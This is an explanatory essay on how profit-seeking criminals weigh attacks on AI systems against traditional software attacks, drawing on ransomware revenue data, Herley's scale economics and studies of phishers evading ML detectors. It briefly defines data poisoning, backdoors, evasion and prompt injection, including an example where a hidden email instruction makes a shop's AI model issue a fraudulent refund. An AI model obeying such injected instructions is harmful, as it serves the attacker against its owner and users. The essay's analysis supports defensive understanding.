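# How criminals weigh the costs and rewards of attacking AI systems against those of attacking ordinary software

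## Who attacks computers for money, and what is there to attack in an AI system?

Cybercrime is crime committed through computers and networks, usually for money. *Financially motivated attackers* break into systems, or deceive the people who use them, to get money they can spend. In recent years, artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which learn from data or follow instructions in ordinary language, have become a new kind of target. Researchers have found many *AI-specific attacks*, which work only because the target learns from data or follows such instructions. But criminals have mostly kept to *traditional software attacks*, which rely on program flaws, stolen passwords or deceived people, and work whether or not the target uses AI.

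### Attackers and their motives

States attack computers to spy or sabotage, activists to protest, and researchers to find out what is possible and publish it. The motive determines what counts as success. A researcher who makes an image classifier fail once in a laboratory has a result to publish. An intelligence service may find it worthwhile to spend a year on one ministry's network. A financially motivated attacker has made a mistake if an attack earns less than it cost, or less than an easier attack would have earned.

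Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the newest edition of the American telecoms company's yearly study, sorts breaches by motive. Money was a motive in all the breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, 99% of those in healthcare and 98% of those in finance and insurance. In public administration, money was a motive in 69% of breaches and espionage in 33%. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because one breach may have several motives.) At utilities, espionage was a more common motive than money (71% against 36%), so a power company has good reason to plan for spies.

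The categories of state and criminal attacker overlap. North Korea steals for revenue, and it took roughly 59% of the more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, according to *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025). States and criminals also rent from the same suppliers. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) describes Iranian state-linked hackers who hide their traffic behind commercial hosting and proxy services of the kind ransomware gangs use.

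### One ransomware case, from entry to payment

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so the victim cannot open them without the attacker's key. The case of Aleksei Volkov, a 26-year-old from St Petersburg whom a US court sent to prison, shows how a ransomware attack usually unfolds.

Volkov found ways into companies' networks and sold them to other criminals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The buyers installed malware that encrypted the victims' data, then demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency. The demands ranged from $300,000 to $15 million, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. Two of at least eight confirmed victims paid a total of about $1.5 million. Volkov charged up to $1,000 for access to a network plus a percentage of the profits, and he received more than $256,000 from those two ransoms, about a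 sixth of the total. CyberScoop put the victims' confirmed losses at over $9 million, about six times what the gang collected.

Criminals in Volkov's trade are called *initial access brokers*. They can profit from ransomware without deploying it or negotiating with anyone. Other specialists do the rest of the work.

Brokers often start from stolen passwords. *Infostealers*, programs that collect the logins saved on an infected computer, supply these in bulk, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes how brokers package the stolen logins for ransomware crews. Among ransomware victims with an earlier password leak, half had the leak within 95 days before the attack. A crew that buys access can then concentrate on spreading through the network, gaining higher privileges and extorting the owner.

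The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, the monitoring firm Darkweb IQ told Chainalysis. The firm attributed the fall to automation, AI-assisted tools and an oversupply of data stolen by infostealer malware. Much of the cheap access is hard to use, and tested access that gives control over a whole corporate network still costs more.

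Criminals can also rent the ransomware. Under *ransomware-as-a-service*, developers supply the program to other criminals, who carry out the attacks. Some developers charge a subscription, so they earn money even when no victim pays, Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace told The Record. People who run these operations risk prison. A US court sentenced Maksim Silnikau, who created the Ransom Cartel operation, to 16 years for attacks on at least 18 companies, according to ThaiCERT's *Creator of Ransom Cartel Ransomware Sentenced to 16 Years in Prison* (2026). "Bulletproof" hosting firms, which accept any paying customer and tolerate abuse, provide the servers.

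*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) reports on years of observation inside a closed Russian crime market. Sellers offered *exploits*, which are working methods of using a software flaw, singly or in ready-made kits. Renting a kit for three weeks, the length of a typical campaign, cost about $700 on average, compared with nearly $3,000 for a standalone exploit. The kits were cheap partly because their exploits were old. Half of the kit exploits reached the market more than nine months after the flaw became public, and no exploit on sale used a flaw that was still unpublished. One developer's work served many buyers, which helps explain why a small number of flaws accounted for most attacks on ordinary internet users.

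Some gangs have recently stopped encrypting victims' files. Instead, they copy the files and threaten to publish them, which saves the work of deploying ransomware across a network. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes leaked chat logs from one such gang, whose members relied on deception, theft from cloud services and even physical insider attacks. Some attacks need little more than a phone and a plausible story. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, warns that several groups now call senior partners at law firms, using the biographies and direct numbers on the firms' websites.

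### What the crime brings in

The three best-known counts measure different things, and the gaps between them are large.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in reported losses for 2025, 26% more than was lost the year before. Fraud accounts for almost 85% of the losses. Victims lost $8.6 billion to fake investments, $3.0 billion to business email compromise (typically a criminal posing as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment), and $2.1 billion to fake technical support. These crimes rely mainly on deceiving people. The total leaves out victims who never filed a complaint, and it measures what victims lost, which is more than what criminals kept.

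The FBI's table attributes only $32 million in losses to ransomware, from 3,611 complaints, or under $9,000 each. The FBI calls this figure artificially low. It normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside repair costs, and it omits reports made directly to FBI field offices. Some victims also report no amount.

Chainalysis estimates that ransomware gangs received about $820 million in 2025, 8% less than in 2024. It follows payments on public cryptocurrency ledgers into wallets it has linked to ransomware through ransom notes, dark-web posts and the disclosures of incident responders, according to SANS, a security training institute. The estimate leaves out payments to wallets nobody has linked to a gang, and it will probably rise as Chainalysis identifies more of them. The first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and the current one is $892 million. Separately, FinCEN (2025),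 the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, found more than $2.1 billion in ransomware payments for 2022 to 2024 in reports that financial institutions must file. That is around $700 million a year, which gives some reason to trust the scale of Chainalysis's estimates.

Using the same tracing method, Chainalysis estimates that access brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, so ransoms totaled about 58 times that amount. This suggests that getting in is a small part of a gang's costs. The ratio is not a profit margin, though, because gangs have many other expenses, some find their own way in, and brokers also sell to one another and to other kinds of criminals.

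Estimates of the typical ransom depend heavily on which cases they include. The median payment was $59,556 among those Chainalysis traced for 2025 and $139,875 in Verizon's data. Among the victims Coveware assisted in the third quarter of 2026, it was $400,000, after rising 167% in three months. The sources agree more closely on how often victims refuse to pay. Verizon's data shows that 69% did not pay, Coveware puts the figure at nearly 80%, and Chainalysis thinks the share of ransoms paid may have fallen to 28%. Chainalysis's estimate is the least reliable because it relies on the gangs' own lists of victims, and some gangs repost old victims or claim other groups' work.

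### How intruders get in

Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 breaches, counting only events in which someone confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. Leaving aside staff errors and insider misuse, 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, 16% with phishing (fraudulent messages that trick the reader into handing over a password or opening a harmful file) and 13% with stolen passwords. Software flaws were the most common starting point for the first time in the report's 19 years.

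Slow repairs are a likelier cause of this than AI, because the data stop in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, as Help Net Security points out. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those already in criminal use, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. With so many known flaws left unpatched, few criminals need a *zero-day exploit*, which targets a flaw that the maker has not yet fixed.

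Verizon's cases come from almost a hundred contributors, such as police forces, insurers and forensic firms, and are not a random sample of all break-ins. The security company Sophos surveyed 2,158 technology and security leaders whose organisations had suffered ransomware. In that survey, email replaced software flaws as the most common method of attack, a place software flaws had held for three years. The order of the methods is therefore uncertain, but both lists consist of traditional attacks.

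### The parts of an AI system

An online shop might have an assistant that answers customers, looks up orders and issues refunds. The model behind it learned from *training data*, a large collection of text or other examples. Training produced the *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run the model. *Servers* load the weights and compute each answer. The shop's programs reach the model with an *access key*, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The *surrounding software* consists of the website, the database, and the code libraries that load and run models. The assistant is an *AI agent* because it can act as well as talk, and its *tools* are the order records and the refund system.

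Most of the AI-specific attacks have standard definitions, which Smith and Ingram set out in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre.

*Data poisoning* means planting material in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. It can install a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, researchers trained a model that identified road signs correctly, except that it mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow square on it.

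*Evasion* means crafting an input that the model will misclassify, without changing the model itself. Researchers have caused a classifier to label a picture of a school bus as an ostrich by adding noise that people cannot see. The technique is more useful to criminals against spam filters and fraud detectors.

*Extraction* means recovering a model's abilities, weights or training data by sending it many queries and studying the answers. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but it becomes an attack when someone does it to a rival's model without permission.

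*Prompt injection* means putting instructions where a language model will read them, so that it serves the attacker instead of its user. The injection is *indirect* when the instructions are in a web page, email or file that the model opens during a task. For example, a customer's email to the shop might contain a hidden instruction for the assistant to refund a purchase nobody made.

| Part | AI-specific attack | Traditional attack on the same part |
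|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning, including backdoors | Break into the store and steal or alter the data |
| Weights | Extraction or distillation through queries | Copy the file from a breached server |
| Servers running the model | Evasion, by sending inputs the model misjudges | Exploit a flaw, then steal computing power or demand a ransom |
| Access keys | None needed | Steal the key and use or resell the access (*LLMjacking*) |
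| Surrounding software | Prompt injection that makes the model write harmful code into it | Exploit a flaw or plant a malicious code library |
| An agent's tools | Prompt injection, direct or indirect | Log in to the tool with a stolen password |

Attackers can reach every part of an AI system by traditional means alone, and they have already used such means. In late 2022, as Smith and Ingram recount, someone uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python code under the name torchtriton, the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. Installation programs installed the malicious package by default, and it sent usernames, system settings and files from the victims' home directories to the attacker. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files used a common storage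 format that can run code as soon as a program opens it, so this attack, like the torchtriton one, did not have to change anything a model had learned.

The security writer Bruce Schneier predicted this pattern in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, a 2020 essay on Schneier on Security. Researchers had made a toy turtle that an image-recognition system took for a gun from any angle. Schneier observed that an intruder in the same system could swap the labels "gun" and "turtle", which is far easier. Likewise, someone could copy a model through clever queries, but the model is more exposed to a thief who breaks into the computer that stores it. Schneier compared this to codebreaking, where spies mostly bypass the mathematics because everything around it is weaker.

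The essay also contains the best argument on the other side. Someone who attacks a model through its inputs uses the system as its owner intended, though for the wrong purpose, and runs less risk than someone who breaks into a network. Such attacks might also cost less to spread across many victims than hacking, which takes skilled work on each target. Whether attacking a model is profitable depends on the type of attack and on what the attacker can turn into money.

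### AI as target and AI as tool

In much of what the press calls "AI crime", criminals use AI as a tool rather than attack an AI system. The FBI tagged 22,364 complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, as related to AI, under the heading of AI "used in cybercrime". The target in these cases is usually a person. Verizon likewise found attackers using AI to choose targets, gain access to systems and write malware. The median attacker sought AI's help on 15 documented techniques. Most of the techniques were familiar, and under 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware used methods with at most one known earlier example.

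Attacks on AI systems are harder to count. The FBI's list of crime types has no category for them, so it would record a hijacked shopping assistant as a data breach or some kind of fraud, if the owner noticed and reported the attack.

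## How does a profit-seeking attacker choose between attacks?

Cormac Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that the internet has too many users for criminals to try every attack on each one. About two billion people were online when Herley wrote, so even two million criminals would have had a thousand users each. The whole internet therefore cannot fit the traditional model used by security engineers, in which one attacker tries every method until something works and one defender has to block them all. Most people also ignored most security advice and came to no regular harm, which is hard to explain if every weakness draws an attack.

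Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, starts from the attacker's accounts instead. A criminal who wants money can keep up an attack only if

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain per target and C is the cost per target. The average includes the failures. If 1 attempt in 50 succeeds and each success brings in $1,000, the average gain is $20, and an attack that costs $25 per attempt loses money. C covers everything the attacker spends, including the work of finding victims and of turning access into cash.

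Herley argues that C is above zero even when software does the work, because free attacks would hit everyone constantly and spam would have crowded out all other internet traffic. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Knowing the name would occasionally open an account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth.

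### Attacks that scale

Herley calls an attack *scalable* if doubling the number of targets adds little to the total cost:

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

Here C(N) is the cost of attacking N users, and ≪ means "is much less than". Phishing emails, computer viruses and web pages that infect visitors through browser flaws all fit the definition. Watching someone type from behind does not, because getting close to a million people costs vastly more than getting close to one. A phishing email that took an hour of research on its recipient doesn't fit either. Any step that needs a person's attention for each target disqualifies an attack, which excludes most known kinds.

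Scale has a price, though. An attack on millions of people is easy to notice, so it alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals.

A criminal who works on victims individually reaches far fewer of them and has to earn more from each. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that this pays only where a few targets hold most of the value and the attacker can tell which ones they are. Wealth is concentrated in this way. By the paper's figure, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so a targeted attacker seeking wealth does best to ignore nearly everybody.

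### Finding a victim who will pay

A target is *viable* if the attack would work and could earn the attacker more money than it costs, so wealth alone does not make a good target. Suppose that 1 target in 10,000 is viable and that the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to succeed. Choosing at random gives 1 success in 10,000 tries, which is 500 times too few. Herley shows that the attacker must find visible signs that are about 500 times more common among viable targets than among the rest.

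By those figures, 100 companies in a million are viable. If half of the viable companies show a certain sign, and only 1 in 1,000 of the others do, an attacker who selects companies by that sign will find 50 good targets and about 1,000 bad ones. That is close to the required 1 in 20, but the attacker misses half of the companies worth attacking. Signs this good are rare. This one is 500 times as common in viable companies as in the others. A mammogram result that suggests cancer is about 14.5 times as common in women who have the disease as in women who do not, and doctors have had decades of research and millions of cases to learn from.

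Profiting from attacks quickly gets harder as viable targets become rarer. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* considers an attacker who, shown one viable and one non-viable target, picks the viable one 90% of the time. A success earns nine times what a failure costs. If 1 person in 10 is viable, the most profitable plan is to attack about 82% of the viable people, or some 82,000 in a population of a million. The same assumptions imply that if 1 in 900 is viable, the best plan reaches about 5% of them, or fewer than 60 people. If 1 in 9,000 is viable, it reaches none of them in most populations of that size. Attackers new to a crime also have to find victims to learn which signs matter, and finding victims is expensive until they know those signs.

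Herley argues that so many scam emails mention a Nigerian fortune because the absurd story puts off sceptical readers before they waste the scammer's time. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails persuade victims. Beginners with little money may just be copying a cheap format that once worked.

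### Why access is not money

Unlike a spy, a thief who has copied files still has to find a buyer, and Herley thought people did not clearly understand how hard that is.

Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves who stole bank passwords needed *money mules*, people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method nobody can reverse, often without knowing what they are part of. Each mule could handle one or two transfers before the bank caught on. The supply of mules, rather than passwords, limited how much thieves could steal, and stolen passwords sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

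Other kinds of access brought in even less. Criminals could sell control of a thousand infected computers in rich countries for $100 to $180. One network of hijacked machines sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. After hours of effort, attackers wiped several devices belonging to the journalist Mat Honan. He felt lucky that they had not gone on to his bank account, but Herley thought they would probably have been disappointed if they had tried.

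### The profit equation

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple formula for the value of an attack. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the paper's main concern is how they might change the sums.) The value is the profit per victim, multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. Their formula separates the one-off cost from the rest, and Herley's condition makes the failures count. Together they give

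profit = N × (p × g − c) − F

N is the number of targets, p is the chance of success with each, g is the gain from a success, and c is the cost of each attempt. F is the *fixed cost*, which the attacker pays once however many targets there are.

If p × g is smaller than c, every extra target loses money. If p × g is larger, the attacker breaks even at F ÷ (p × g − c) targets. An attack is scalable in Herley's sense as long as F is large compared with N × c.

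The equation explains why criminals neglect obscure software. As Carlini and colleagues note, an exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. The equation also explains why criminals have treated their victims so much alike. A laptop may hold a document its owner would pay a lot to keep private, but searching every infected machine for one would raise c, whereas encrypting everything works the same way on all of them.

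Real criminals have three more things to consider. One is delay, since money that arrives next year is worth less to them than money today. Another is arrest, which they can treat as a cost equal to its probability multiplied by the harm it would do them. The last is *opportunity cost*, the profit they give up by not spending the same time and money on the best alternative.

In a hypothetical example, a small gang can either send bulk emails that steal logins or make carefully researched phone calls to company accountants.

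| | Bulk emails | Researched calls |
|---|---|---|
| Targets (N) | 50,000 | 40 |
| Chance of success (p) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Gain per success (g) | $1,500 | $20,000 |
| Cost per target (c) | $0.05 | $600 |
| Fixed cost (F) | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit | $9,500 | $15,000 |
| Time needed | 1 month | 3 months |

The calls earn more per campaign, but in three months the gang could run three email campaigns and make $28,500, which is $13,500 more than it would make from the calls. Now suppose the gang discounts its gains by 10% for delay and faces a 2% chance of an arrest it would pay $250,000 to avoid. After adjusting for both, the calls are worth $6,000 and the emails $19,000.

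Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. With delay and arrest again left out, if spam filters learn to recognise the emails after the first month and halve their success rate, the second and third campaigns earn only $2,000 each. The total then drops to $13,500, and the calls earn more. But if only 1 accountant in 40 falls for the calls, the gang loses $5,000 on them. Criminals have to guess p before they start, and they have little to base the guess on when the kind of attack is new.

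### Why attackers keep their old tools

Fixed costs also affect when an attacker changes methods. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, study mass attackers, who go after large numbers of computers of modest value. Such an attacker already has an exploit that works. Its income shrinks as owners repair their machines, but slowly, and keeping it going costs almost nothing. A new exploit needs a large payment up front. The best plan is to do nothing until the old exploit has worn out, and the paper derives the waiting time T\* as

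T\* = (1/δ) × log[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × M ]

C is the cost of the new exploit and r is the revenue per machine, so C/r is the number of machines the attacker must compromise to recover that cost. M is the number of machines that the new exploit would reach but the old one does not. δ measures the attacker's impatience, and λ is the rate at which owners install patches. The attacker waits longer if the new exploit costs more, and less time if it reaches many new machines.

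The model predicts that mass attackers will use only one exploit for each version of a program, because a second flaw in the same version adds no new machines (M is zero). It also predicts that they will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit reliably and will be slow to start using new ones. Under ordinary assumptions about impatience, the predicted wait is 100 days or more.

Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on about two million records of attacks that the antivirus company Symantec had detected on its customers' computers. The records cover up to three years and end in 2013. For pairs of attacks on similar machines, the researchers checked whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first, a flaw in a different version of the same program, or another flaw in the same version. In every type of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw. Among attacks 1,000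 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. Attackers also favoured flaws that were simple to exploit.

Internet Explorer seemed to break the rule, because attackers often used two different flaws in version 7. The researchers traced this to a single pair of exploits. The code for one was essentially a rearrangement of the other with the variables renamed, so the second exploit took almost no work to write, which is consistent with the model. For server software, the predicted difference between the second and third kinds of pair was too small to distinguish from chance.

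The regression explains only around 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked, and the data cannot show which attacks came from the same person. The pattern could also arise if very few people were able to write exploits, although the authors think the busy market in exploits is evidence against that. Still, the model fits the finding, which the paper takes from earlier studies, that mass attacks on the web used about 100 of the 50,000 flaws then listed in public databases.

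Newer data support part of this. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that time. The ratio was 1.9% a year earlier. Both percentages include flaws exploited only once, so they do not show a rise from the earlier figure of 100 in 50,000. GreyNoise's *Mass Internet Exploitation in 2024* reports that 40% of the flaws attackers exploited that year were at least four years old.

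The prediction of slowness has held up less well. Of the 495 flaws, VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation within a day of publication for 114, while 148 went more than a year without any such evidence. Ransomware gangs can be even faster. Among the flaws from 2025 that VulnCheck linked to ransomware, 56.4% were discovered because someone was already exploiting them as zero-days. That would be odd for the model's mass attacker, who earns little from each machine, but a gang that can collect hundreds of thousands of dollars from one company can afford a much larger F.

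The model also has an exception that matters for AI. If the cost of a new exploit falls to zero, attackers no longer have a reason to wait, and in the model they again try everything.

### How ransomware changed the sums

The 2014 magazine version of Herley's paper, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, devoted one sentence to ransomware, describing it as a strategy that worked best on people without good backups. Ransomware gangs now receive around $800 million a year. A study Herley cited estimated the income of all the world's spammers at tens of millions of dollars.

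Cryptocurrency removed the bottleneck Herley had identified, which was recruiting mules. It crosses borders within minutes and no bank can reverse the payment, so a gang can collect a ransom without them. Extortion also removed the need to find a buyer. Most stolen company files are worth little to strangers, but a company that cannot work without them may pay a great deal to get them back. Companies are also easier to assess than individuals, since many publish their size and line of business.

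Ransomware scores well on every term in the formula that Carlini and colleagues use. The gain per victim is high, almost any machine that stores data is a suitable target, and criminals can get ready-made tools for the last stage. Herley's condition still holds, but the estimate of g went out of date. Anyone who now judges an attack on AI systems unprofitable could also be relying on an estimate that will go out of date.

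The campaigns of the gang known as Clop come close to an experimental test of the equation. Clop obtains a zero-day exploit for a program that companies use to transfer or store files, steals data from as many of those companies as it can before anyone notices, and extorts them without encrypting anything. F is therefore high, c is low and N is large. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) gives payment rates for the first four of Clop's five campaigns. GuidePoint Security's *The Economics of Clop’s Zero-Day Campaigns* (March 2026) counts payments confirmed on cryptocurrency ledgers.

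| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share paying (Coveware) | Confirmed payments (GuidePoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2020–21 | 100 to 300 or more | about 25% | none given |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | about 20% | $5.3 million from 3 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | about 2.5% | $34.3 million from 6 |
| Cleo, 2024–25 | 350 or more | none among its clients | $12.4 million from 9 |
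| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | 234 claimed | no figure, but very low | $3 million from 1 |

Coveware cites a report that the Accellion exploit sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, and thinks the campaign that used it probably earned tens of millions. Coveware says victims later learned that paying did not free them from reporting the breach or protect them from lawsuits, and that gangs often kept the data anyway.

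Coveware and GuidePoint differ on how many victims paid. Coveware's rate for GoAnywhere implies 20 to 30 payers, but GuidePoint found three. GuidePoint also found nine victims who paid over Cleo, where Coveware saw none. Each company probably sees only part of the total. For MOVEit, Lawfare reports 2,773 affected organisations and cites Coveware's earlier estimate that Clop would make $75 million to $100 million.

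The confirmed payments do not show a steady decline either. They come to about $41,000 per organisation for GoAnywhere, $12,000 for MOVEit, $35,000 for Cleo and $13,000 for Oracle. Clop earned so much from MOVEit mainly because the attack reached so many organisations. There is good evidence that a large N no longer guarantees a large income, but weaker evidence for how fast p has fallen.

Even the Oracle campaign may have made a profit, if its exploit cost about as much as the one for Accellion. But Clop also had to sort and host terabytes of stolen files, and the money was slow to arrive. The break-ins may have begun in July 2025, according to GuidePoint Security, and Clop was still naming new victims in February 2026.

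Clop's choice looks worse when opportunity cost is considered. Akira, a gang that encrypts its victims' servers, took more than $73 million in 2025, compared with about $15 million for Clop's Cleo and Oracle campaigns combined. These figures are revenues, and nobody outside the gangs knows what either spent. GuidePoint says some legal systems treat data theft less severely than shutting down a business, so Clop may be giving up some income to lower its risk of a long sentence.

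Coveware expects gangs to return to encryption for the same reason. But in the last quarter of 2025, about 25% of its clients who had suffered only data theft paid, compared with about 20% of all its clients. Encryption's advantage seems to be the size of the payments, since the very large ones came mostly from companies that could not otherwise get back to work.

### Where the model falls short

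Ransomware gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 even though their total income fell by 8%, The Record reports. If both figures are right, they earned almost 40% less per attack. Cheaper access could explain the increase in attacks, since a lower c makes poorer targets worth trying. Police action has also broken large gangs into many small ones, some with malware so badly made that victims can undo the encryption without paying. Some of these new gangs may be losing money, and some of the claimed attacks may be invented.

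There is better evidence that criminals copy one another. After Clop's early successes, other groups tried mass data theft against customers of the cloud storage company Snowflake in 2024 and against customer-management software in 2025. Most victims did not pay, according to Coveware, and the method was already past its most profitable period when these groups adopted it.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. It describes cybercrime as a world of small start-ups without investors. A criminal who spends a year on a new technique has no salary in the meantime and no protection from rivals who steal the idea, so most rely on old scripts and ready-made services. New kinds of attack come mainly from universities, security companies and governments, and many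 never leave the laboratory. The paper's example is Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it. Criminals have largely ignored it, although researchers have studied it closely.

People in these forums also want things other than money. Hughes and colleagues describe a culture in which members prize technical skill, and beginners value the company and the identity as much as the knowledge. Others do dull, badly paid work keeping criminal services running, although a model based only on profit would predict that many of them would leave for better jobs. Allodi and colleagues allow for such motives by counting admiration on a hacker forum as "revenue". That makes their model more realistic but harder to prove wrong, because nobody can measure the admiration. The forum evidence is also biased, because the researchers deliberately left out organised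 crime groups and states, which probably handle the largest sums and plan most carefully.

Criminals who copy proven attacks and criminals who carefully calculate their profits can look the same to someone trying to predict crime, because reusing a proven method keeps F low. They differ when a profitable attack exists that nobody has tried. Careful calculators would find it, while imitators would ignore it until somebody publicly made money from it, and then many would adopt it at once. So an attack that criminals ignore may be unprofitable, or it may be profitable but not yet have a well-known success.

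## Why do criminals fool machine-learning detectors with simple tricks?

Evasion is the AI-specific attack that criminals know best. Anyone who sends spam, builds phishing pages or spends from stolen cards has to get past software trained on earlier spam, phishing and fraud, and criminals have attacked those detectors for longer than any other kind of AI system. Academic researchers have studied evasion for more than 20 years and have developed a powerful general method, but criminals appear to make almost no use of it. Since criminals already profit from evasion, the most likely reason is that the researchers' method takes too much effort or money.

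### Computing an evasive input

A detector turns its input into numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a screenshot, and computes a score from them. The *gradient* shows how much a slight increase in each number would change the score. An attacker who has the gradient can shift every number a little in the direction that lowers the score. The result is an *adversarial example*, an altered input that a person would label the same as the original but the model labels incorrectly.

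A hypothetical detector takes in 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction, which nobody would notice, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the shifts are equally small but random, most of them cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.01. Knowing the right direction for each pixel makes the attack a hundred times stronger. In a neural network, the right directions change as the input changes, so the attacker recalculates them and shifts the pixels again.

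An attacker who holds the model's weights can calculate the gradient directly. One who doesn't can estimate it by submitting many slightly different inputs and watching the score, or can train a substitute model and compute changes that fool it, though these often fail against the real target. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite realistic tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with perfect knowledge.

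Criminals seldom have a detector's weights, and the feedback they get is poor. The main historical evidence on what they do instead of computing gradients comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a paper by academics and staff of Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence. It describes a commercial phishing detector whose scores outsiders never see. To test a page against it, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether it was blocklisted. The phisher would get only a late yes or no, but estimating a gradient requires a quick answer to each of many small changes.

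Even free access to a model's gradient might not help attackers much. In a 2022 exchange on Twitter, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at Sophos, argued that computing an adversarial example is easy compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no shared mark for defenders to recognise. He bet that if someone used most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours and the attacker would have to rewrite the tool. In the profit equation, the attacker would keep paying F and reach only a small N each time.

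Berlin was answering Battista Biggio, a leading researcher in the field, who had argued that the research helps raise attackers' costs and shows that models do not learn what people expect. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two men had different attackers in mind. Berlin meant someone who attacks in bulk, while many research papers describe someone subtle. Most criminals who need to get past a spam or malware filter are closer to the bulk attacker, because each victim is worth little to them.

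### Facebook's four layers

Most papers on evading spam filters assume that a single model examines the content and immediately tells the sender its verdict. Facebook's defences, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe them, look quite different. A spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link has to get through four layers:

- *Automation* checks whether a script or bot is acting. This layer also stops anyone who tries to estimate a gradient by sending rapid queries.
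- *Access* checks whether the account has a legitimate right to post, since most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts.
- *Activity* looks at behaviour, such as how fast the account acts and how it connects with other users.
- *Application* examines the content itself. This is where Facebook uses the nudity and hate-speech classifiers that researchers like to attack.

A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer of defense blocked the post. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit without any warning. Facebook may ban the user, remove the post, make the user solve a puzzle that is easy only for people, or wait. The same post can get different responses at different times, which makes it hard to learn from trial and error.

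A perfect adversarial image would defeat only the last layer. A single spam post earns almost nothing, so the spammer would still have to post in bulk, which the earlier layers catch. Someone who patiently imitated an ordinary user might evade the activity layer, but Facebook accepts that risk because the imitation costs more than the few posts would earn.

The paper gives no figures for how much spam gets through, and one of its authors worked for Facebook's owner. So it is better evidence that altering pixels is a poor use of spammers' resources than that Facebook's defences work well.

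### What phishers did in July 2022

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples in real use. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

The company's phishing detector uses several image classifiers for tasks such as matching logos and finding login forms, and it sends pages it can't score confidently to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of inputs. For the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most, it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that looked like possible evasion. The rest had confused the detector only because they differed from its training data, for example by showing a company's new logo.

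| Trick | Pages using it |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Adding duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Adding a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguising the login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

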